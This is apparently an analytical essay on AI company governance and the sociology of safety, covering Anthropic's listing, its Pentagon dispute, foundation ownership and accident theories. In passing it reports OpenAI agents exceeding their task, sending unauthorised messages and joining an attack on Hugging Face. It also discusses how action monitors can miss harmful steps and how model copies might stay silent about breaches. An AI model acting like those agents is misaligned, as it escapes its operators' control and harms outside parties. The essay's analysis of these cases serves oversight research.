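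Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also helping to fund it. Anthropic announced that Google, Broadcom, NVIDIA, AMD, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC Partners bought $26.0 billion of its Class N shares in a private sale when it listed. Five of the seven already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Amazon, another supplier, held 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google held 13.4%, before the banks' option to buy extra shares slightly reduced both figures. Class N shares carry no vote on general matters, so holders cannot use them to elect a director.

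The suppliers' contracts are a more likely source of influence. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for equipment. The debt normally carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the balance instead of paying in cash. UA.News reports that if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the debt can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion in interest in the first year, and Broadcom could receive shares worth about $49 billion.

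A delayed model could therefore make Anthropic's borrowing more expensive even if every director supported the delay. Google's funding also depends partly on revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked these out in the public documents, so outsiders cannot tell how long a delay would have to be to put that money at risk. Zinner rightly adds that these rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. Some suppliers might even gain if Anthropic slowed down. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that the major cloud providers sell their own AI models.

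The listing has eased the pressure for now. Google's purchase immediately gave Anthropic about $10 billion that it could previously have drawn only by meeting conditions. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the whole sale. It already had $132 billion in cash and investments, according to *Oversubscription proves appetite, not understanding* (2026), a column in The Business Times. Together these would cover the coming year's commitments about three and a half times over, so Anthropic can afford to delay a model by a few months. But they cover only about a quarter of its total commitments, and it needs years of growth to pay the rest. The column notes that much of Anthropic's spending on AI is fixed by contract, while Meta can reconsider its own.

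Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that OpenAI had adapted its original nonprofit whenever it needed funds, and that nobody had ever chosen the resulting arrangement as the best one possible. He said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreements if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

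Anthropic's listing suggests that investors will accept an unusual structure if they want the shares enough. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that demand neared seven times the number of shares on offer. But the company sold only about 6% of itself, during a boom in AI investment. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called the structure "deviously self-serving" and wanted a much larger discount. Anthropic may have more trouble raising money on these terms if its growth slows.

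### The cost of waiting alone

Competition can make a company abandon a safety rule that it would willingly follow if its rivals did the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies will each earn $10 billion from their next models if they release them at the same time, whether both release early or both wait three months for more tests. If only one waits, it earns $6 billion and its rival earns $14 billion. Each company earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both may drop their own rules even if they sincerely support a common one.

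Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic also plans to use its AI to build better AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if that effort fails. It made a similar argument about competitors in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

The argument is coherent but convenient, because a company can wait indefinitely for its competitors to agree. A company serious about a common rule should be willing to propose one with a date, a threshold and a way to check compliance, so that its rivals would have to accept or refuse it.

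A company's lead can also shrink quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Directors who thought in June that the company could withstand a long delay might have changed their minds by September.

New companies may also decide against special structures. Gioino reports that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who took part in the events of November 2023, later founded AI companies without giving anyone the power to protect a mission against investors. Fried says getting approval from Anthropic's trust or its directors "can throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. If he is right, such structures could become rarer even if existing companies keep theirs. But two founders are too few to establish a trend, and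 they may have had other reasons for their choice.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government punished Anthropic for limiting how customers could use its model, Claude. Dario Amodei feared that the military would use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and he refused to remove the limit. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. By March the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, a label it usually applies to companies tied to hostile governments.

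The Pentagon issued two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the risk depended on what the company did. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and in the judges' view the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the military considered necessary and allowed by the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply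 chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News report, quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. This creates a dilemma for AI companies, because building a limit into a model lets the public rely on it more but gives a military customer more reason to distrust the product.

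Anthropic held to its limits at some cost, which is better evidence of commitment than a clause in its charter. Amodei first refused the Pentagon before the founders received their 50.1% of the votes in November, so voting control cannot explain that refusal, although the Business Times column credits it with letting him refuse. It may help him keep refusing. The cost was also bearable, since no single customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had suggested in June that the dispute might draw attention to the company's public benefit status and lead some investors to discount the shares.

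The dispute was about how the military may use a finished model, so it provides little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a similar loss to test a model for longer. Governments can also strengthen a company's constraints, as California and Delaware did at OpenAI.

### Employees' shares and their beliefs

Employees who own shares lose money when their company delays a profitable product. An employee with $2 million of shares loses $100,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 5%. In OpenAI's 2023 staff revolt, employees' financial interest and their loyalty to Altman both gave them reason to support him.

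The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", concerned the speed of AI development, which partly determines the value of their own shares. People who sign such a letter put their beliefs ahead of at least some of their financial interest, but they give up much less than they would by resigning. The employees most worried about their careers or their shares are also the least likely to sign.

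Staff who want slower development also have a weaker threat to resign than OpenAI's staff had in 2023, when Microsoft offered them jobs doing the same work. No large employer offers jobs building frontier models more slowly, and if the worried researchers resign, the colleagues who remain are likely to be more comfortable with the pace.

In September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its title is nearly the same as the letter's, though this does not show that the letter persuaded him. If executives agree with their staff about the danger but will slow down only when competitors do, the staff have gained a public statement but no change to the release schedule.

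Rijo reports that Anthropic employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival, which gives them another reason not to leave for one. Mowshowitz believes employees can help the founders overrule the trust. If so, anyone who leaves for a competitor in protest also gives up a say in that decision. But the stock-market listing gives employees more independence, because they can eventually sell their ordinary shares to the public. An employee who has already sold most of her shares has less money at stake when she argues for a delay.

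### What holds if all the insiders agree?

Supermajority rules protect a structure from being changed by a majority smaller than the required threshold. According to The Business Times column, even after the founders' special share has gone, shareholders would need 85% of all Class A shares to take back the trust's board seats. If holders of only 80% of the shares vote, the proposal fails even if they all support it. But the rule does little to stop a group that has another way to change the structure, as the founders and employees together perhaps do.

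Fried, commenting before the listing, thought investors' power to end the trust made the arrangement workable. He said trustees who know investors can remove them will "back off" if investors strongly object to their plans. That may reassure shareholders, but it makes the trust less reliable as a way to stop a dangerous release, because large investors would probably object most strongly to an expensive delay.

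When all the insiders want to change an arrangement, rights held by an outside body protect it best. Two attorneys general used such rights to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control. xAI needed no outside approval to give up its public benefit status. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls in between, because its trustees are independent of the shareholders but no public official has to consent if the trustees and the company agree to weaken the trust.

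Outside protection can also erode. Attorneys general leave office, and their successors may care less about an old agreement. A company can ask for one small change at a time, or wait until it can argue that a refusal would threaten its survival. Attorneys general must also decide how much public money and attention to devote to a dispute with a very rich company.

Publicity makes governance arrangements harder to change but cannot prevent changes. Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements as part of its listing, according to Rijo, so outsiders will be able to compare later versions with these. They could not have done that in 2023, when critics complained that the trust agreement was secret. The comparison will matter only if someone who notices a change can act on it, such as a customer who can cancel a contract or an attorney general who can sue.

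Leaders who believe in a mission can keep to a limit that no law requires, as Anthropic's did in the dispute with the Pentagon. This protection ends when they change their minds or leave. Fried argues that a structure has to work with "successors who are not as congenial" as the people now in charge. Sincere belief can also weaken a constraint, because a founder who is sure the world is safer with his company in the lead may see a rule that slows it down as a threat to the mission.

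### Companies owned by foundations

Denmark has much longer experience with companies whose controlling owner has a purpose other than profit. Foundations control several of its largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Typically, a founder gives a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners and cannot simply return the shares. A public authority supervises the foundation and must approve changes to its charter, so insiders cannot rewrite it alone.

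Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies with colleagues since the 1990s. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote an estimate from this research that a company has about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years if a foundation owns it, and about 10% otherwise. His studies of financial performance have generally found that foundation-owned companies do about as well as others.

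The survival figures probably exaggerate what foundations achieve, because founders are more likely to set up a foundation for a company that is already successful. Foundations also rarely sell their companies, while an ordinary company may disappear because a competitor paid a high price for it. The performance results matter more here because they count against the claim that a company must decline without profit-seeking shareholders in control.

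OpenAI resembles the Danish model in that a foundation with a minority of the capital controls the board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77% of its votes, while the OpenAI Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group and appoints all its directors. In October 2025, when Novo Nordisk was losing ground in weight-loss drugs, its chair and the other independent directors announced that they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation about the board's membership. A foundation with little more than a quarter of the capital can therefore reshape the board of a very large listed company. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted its company to compete better, which is easier to justify to investors than delay.

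Henry Hansmann and Thomsen examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies and found that they performed better financially when the foundation's leadership was more separate from the company's. Although this finding is a correlation and concerns profits, it gives little support to OpenAI's defence of its overlapping boards.

The comparison with Denmark is weakest on capital. Many Danish companies grew over decades, largely out of their own profits, so their foundations could keep large stakes. An AI company may raise more in one year than such a company did in its first fifty, and a foundation that cannot buy new shares will own less and less of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to solve this with special shares whose rights to choose directors do not shrink, but those shares have existed for only a few years. The Danish research also measured survival and profit, and a company can survive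 and make money while releasing dangerous products.

### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter prefer a less encouraging precedent. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board whose members chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. For two decades, any disagreements stayed private. A conflict became public in 2021, when the board refused to renew the Israeli licence.

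Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell by 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, a loss of between $20 billion and $26 billion. Seven American states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion. Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's directors in 2022 by making the licensee's rights permanent, and later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company. It also removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield left during the dispute.

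The boycotts cannot explain the whole fall in Unilever's value. In January 2022, for example, investors reacted badly to the company's attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Fried and Reiter argue more convincingly that the directors damaged their own cause. But the directors had taken a public position on one of the world's most divisive conflicts. An AI company's safety committee that privately asks for another month of tests is much less likely to provoke a boycott.

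Fried and Reiter count three companies with mission guardians, and two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, had a public crisis, which makes the record look very bad. They leave out the Danish foundations, which can also overrule outside investors, presumably because those foundations own large stakes in their companies.

Legally, Ben & Jerry's resembles DeepMind after its sale to Google more than OpenAI or Anthropic. The rights of Ben & Jerry's independent directors came from an agreement with its parent company. The parent owned the business and could transfer the part in dispute to someone else. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust choose directors of the main company, and the Foundation can also block a sale of material assets. But neither controls the computing power or the researchers that an AI company needs.

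## What can organisational sociology not say about safety?

The theories of legitimacy and decoupling help explain how organisations win support and why staff neglect official rules. Like the Danish research on foundations, they do not measure how likely an AI model is to cause harm.

### Trust and danger can move apart

Legitimacy is a belief, so it changes when an audience learns something, and the danger may have changed long before that. The AI Safety Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment days before the attack on Hugging Face, but that ranking did not make OpenAI's test network safer.

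A company can also lose trust by acting carefully. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR study data on its unreleased models and interview its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae reported this under the headline *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026). A company that lets nobody measure its pace avoids such headlines. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but the public still learned more than it would have from a company that invited nobody in.

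Some audiences do have good reasons to trust a company. An employee who reads test results every day knows more than a shareholder, so it helps to ask what those who trust it have seen. Legitimacy also affects whether people carry out a decision, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. It may help predict whether researchers would obey an order to stop a training run, but the board can't use it to decide whether to give that order.

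### A diagnosis that fits every failure

Decoupling adds very little to the facts of an accident, because an investigator can almost always find some form of it afterwards. If staff broke a rule, the investigator can call that policy–practice decoupling. If they followed the rule and the accident happened anyway, the investigator can call it means–ends decoupling. If there was no rule, the investigator can say the company kept its policy vague to satisfy outsiders.

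To test the diagnosis, someone has to make a prediction beforehand and say what would count against it. The obvious rival explanation is ordinary error. Overworked staff should break easy rules about as often as burdensome ones, and they should sometimes err on the side of caution, for example by holding back a harmless model. Under decoupling, breaches should cluster among rules that are burdensome and hard for outsiders to check, and they should nearly always favour speed. If a company had 20 easy, visible rules and 20 burdensome, hidden ones, carelessness would be a good enough explanation for breaking five of each. It would be much less plausible if the company broke one of the first group and nine of the second.

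Self-interest alone would produce the same pattern, so this test doesn't show that a sociological theory is needed. Bromley and Powell's argument about inspection supports a more distinctive prediction, that when outside evaluators arrive at an AI company, staff should skip fewer tests, but completed tests should miss almost as many dangers as before. If skipped tests and missed dangers fell by similar amounts in 2027, that would count against the theory.

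Anthropic provided an opportunity to make a prediction in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company had probably already crossed its own policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against that policy.

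Someone who believes in decoupling could have predicted in writing that day that Anthropic would deny crossing the threshold, narrow the threshold's definition or delay its answer. If Anthropic instead declared the threshold crossed and did everything the policy then required, the prediction would have failed. One case would not settle much, because Cotra's reading might be wrong and a denial might be honest. Twenty such predictions, made in advance for several companies, would be much better evidence about decoupling than another explanation of the last accident.

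### When obedience works against the purpose

Even a correct diagnosis of decoupling doesn't show whether a safeguard works. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, tried to connect the theory with results by examining voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade. He called a field opaque when observers struggle to see what organisations do, link it to outcomes, and measure those outcomes. Opacity arises because many causes interact, suitable practices vary from place to place, and outsiders cannot watch what organisations do.

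People who write rules for such a field worry, with reason, that companies will only pretend to follow them. So they write detailed, uniform rules, attach rewards and penalties, and teach everyone the same "best practices". This makes cheating harder, but it also stops people from adapting to local conditions or using a better method that the rule-writers had not imagined.

Fairtrade, for example, banned child labour outright. According to critics Wijen quotes, many small farmers said enforcing the ban risked cutting their families' income, and with it their children's chances of going to school. These critics also thought that forcing small farmers into cooperatives had worsened exploitation by established cocoa bosses. If they are right, the farmers who complied most fully with Fairtrade's rules could end up further from the goal of those rules.

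AI safety is opaque in all three ways. Nobody fully understands why a model behaves as it does, a test that suits a chatbot may be useless for an agent, and outsiders rarely see the tests. Wijen suggests that rule-makers look for side effects before they set a rule, select and train people who believe in its goal, and combine a few universal rules with specialised ones for different circumstances. For example, an AI company might require a tested way to stop any run and add separate rules for tests of a model's hacking ability.

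The argument is plausible but largely untested. Wijen offered propositions and illustrations, and he acknowledged that studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether sustainability standards help. Decrinis extends the same trade-off to companies' ethics programmes in *Means versus Ends in Business Ethics*. A regulator cannot learn from either work whether a particular test for dangerous capabilities does more good than harm, because that has to be found out by experiment.

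Haack and Schoeneborn argue that institutional theory should not be used to judge whether rules achieve their goals. They say goals are not fixed, because organisations often discover what they want from the means they already have. In their view, the theory is best at explaining what rules mean to people. In *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, Wijen (2015) called it "no less than outrageous" to suggest that scholars should study failed rules without looking for better ones.

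Haack and Schoeneborn seem right about what the theory can establish on its own. Their point about shifting goals is weaker for catastrophes, since people do not need years of negotiation to agree that an engineered pandemic would be bad. But Wijen's wish for useful results does not provide a way to measure them, and the resources a company devotes to safety are a poor substitute for such a measure. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computing to safety in one week of July 2026, and that the company called computing power an imperfect measure of its attention to safety.

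### Thirty releases without a disaster

A clean record proves little about safety. Suppose a company has made 30 releases without a disaster, and that the releases were independent and equally risky. If the risk per release is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^30. This chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, which is the 95% upper bound on the risk. By the usual statistical standard, 30 clean releases therefore cannot rule out a risk of nearly one in ten per release.

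| True risk of disaster per release | Chance of 30 clean releases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

The record alone can't rule out a 10% risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is that high. A company whose releases each carried a 1% risk of disaster would still have a clean record about three times out of four, and that risk would be appalling if the disaster could kill millions of people. To bring the upper bound below 1%, the company would need 299 clean releases, which would take about 30 years at ten a year.

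The assumptions also make the company's record look better than it is. Newer models can do more than older ones, so 30 safe releases of weaker models are even less evidence that the next one will be safe. Better evidence has to come from other sources, such as tests with known error rates or a full list of near misses. Investors and staff may still find a clean record reassuring long before it includes enough releases to justify their confidence.

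### When the staff are AI systems

Theories of organisation assume human members who interpret rules, resist some of them and report what they see. Weber described officials who believed in the offices they obeyed, and the newer officials in Tilcsik's study believed in the rules. These theories may not fit research at Anthropic, where AI systems now do a large part of the work.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures Anthropic published in September 2026. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

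Anthropic devised this index itself, based it on internal messages and other work records, and calls it a prototype. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any of the work measured, which would mean finding a problem, solving it and deploying the solution without a person. METR's later investigation also found that people remained in charge and mostly used AI as an assistant. Infobae reports METR's estimate of the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, with AI responsible for very roughly 80% of it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered such polls very weak evidence.

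The company therefore still has human members, but more of their work is checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review of code had become the bottleneck. No person sees most of what the agents do. A monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach human staff.

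Automation of this kind could reduce policy–practice decoupling, because when software checks each step, it is harder for an agent to quietly ignore a rule than it is for an official. But the number of blocked actions does not show how many harmful ones got through. If the monitor caught 90% of harmful actions and blocked no harmless ones, it would have missed roughly 2,400 harmful actions in August.

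A group of AI agents may also be less likely than a group of employees to report a breach. If 100 employees know about a breach and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 87%. If 100 copies of one model all react in the same way, the chance stays at 2%. Real copies do vary, since a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. But they share their training, so they probably have more blind spots in common than people from different backgrounds. The company could also use that training to make its agents report every breach they notice, which no employer can do with people, or to make them keep quiet.

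It is unclear whether a model believes in an office or a rule as Weber's officials did. Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and record which instruction it obeys when its task conflicts with company policy. Nobody could have done that with a civil servant, but a model is more likely to realise that the situation is a test.

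### Three theories of dangerous work

Some sociologists have studied hazardous technology directly. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, argued that serious accidents are bound to happen sooner or later in systems with both "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling". Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that each failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. OpenAI's agents gave an example of interactive complexity when they turned an internal service into a message board. Software that acts in seconds is naturally prone to tight coupling.

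On Perrow's view, an AI company should separate its systems, limit the connections between agents and build in delays. If it cannot do this and a failure could be catastrophic, it should abandon the project, as he recommended for nuclear power.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked instead why some organisations run dangerous systems with so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, and called them high-reliability organisations. Staff constantly looked for small failures, and in an emergency the person who knew most made the decision, whatever their rank. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who developed this research, retell the case of a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck. His commanders diverted the aircraft in the air to land bases, and the next day they commended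 him in a formal ceremony.

An AI company that followed this research would let junior staff halt any test and thank them even if the alarm proved false. The advice is attractive, but the researchers chose organisations with good records, so it is hard to know how many careless organisations had the same habits, or how much luck mattered. Aircraft carrier crews also practise thousands of landings with planes that change slowly, while an AI company replaces its main technology every few months.

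Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concerns the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the rubber seals in a joint of a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through the joint. After earlier flights, engineers had found seal damage that nobody had originally expected. They analysed it and judged it acceptable, and the shuttle kept flying until such damage seemed normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold, but they could not prove the danger from their data, and their managers overruled them.

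Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures and believed the risk was acceptable, so policy–practice decoupling describes the case badly. Her account suggests that an AI company should write down what it considers acceptable before the first warning, and compare each new anomaly with that standard instead of with the previous anomaly. The company should also ask those who want to continue to show that continuing is safe. OpenAI's staff may have normalised a warning too, since a team noticed agents' unauthorised messages a month before other staff let the test continue. But Vaughan had NASA's internal documents, and without similar records from OpenAI this is a guess made with hindsight.

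| Theory | Main source of accidents | What an AI company should do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrow's normal accidents | Complexity and tight coupling | Isolate agents, slow them down, and abandon what it cannot make safe | Both properties are hard to measure before an accident |
| High-reliability research | Inattention to small failures | Let junior staff stop work, reward reports and study near misses | It drew on organisations with good records and fairly stable technology |
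| Vaughan's normalisation of deviance | Gradual acceptance of warning signs | Keep the original limits and demand evidence of safety | The pattern is much easier to see afterwards |

High-reliability researchers favour overlapping safeguards, while Perrow warned that each new safeguard is another part that can fail or mislead. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons, and his findings mostly supported Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing a fence and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

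*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a related idea, that organisations under regulatory pressure spread responsibility for AI across so many departments that nobody can act quickly, even as they look better governed. The paper has no data and has not been peer-reviewed. It mainly concerns banks, hospitals and other organisations that depend on outside suppliers for AI, whereas an AI developer controls its own models. Even so, a fifth committee at OpenAI would have done little to help the staff on call on 27 June.

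The theories also disagree about experts. High-reliability researchers would defer to the people closest to the work, but the engineers closest to the shuttle's seals had helped to make the damage seem normal. A company could address both concerns by letting the staff nearest a run stop it on their own and requiring someone with no part in its history to approve a restart. A needless restart may do much more harm than a needless stop, which usually wastes money and time. This arrangement would not answer Perrow's objection about failures that spread too fast for anyone to react. Those require isolation or an automatic stop, and a second monitor built on the same model as the first may miss the same things.

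### Safeguards that already exist

Sociology is more useful once a safeguard exists. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI had monitors but did not run them on its hacking tests. An engineer can show that a monitor works, but explaining why nobody switched it on requires knowing who would have had to ask, how much the delay would have hurt them, and whether their managers would have approved.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, takes this reasoning further. He thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely to start with people following the best safety practices of their day. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which reliably does what its owners want but still leaves the world in danger of nuclear war, for institutional rather than technical reasons.

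Casper's claim has the same flaw as diagnosing decoupling after the event. After a disaster, experts tend to add the missing precaution to their idea of best practice, so hardly anyone seems to have followed best practice. He also suspects that techniques for making AI systems pursue their operators' goals are probably good enough already. That is hard to reconcile with the agents that went far beyond their task in July.

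Steven Byrnes, another researcher, replied to Casper that if people are going to build AI far more capable than humans, someone must devise adequate precautions and someone must make sure developers follow them. He expects both to be very hard. He points out that high-security laboratories were worth inventing even though some scientists still study dangerous viruses in less secure ones. Sociologists could begin their part of this work by asking an AI company two things it can answer today: who would have to approve running the existing monitor on every internal test, and what that person would lose if a test finished late.
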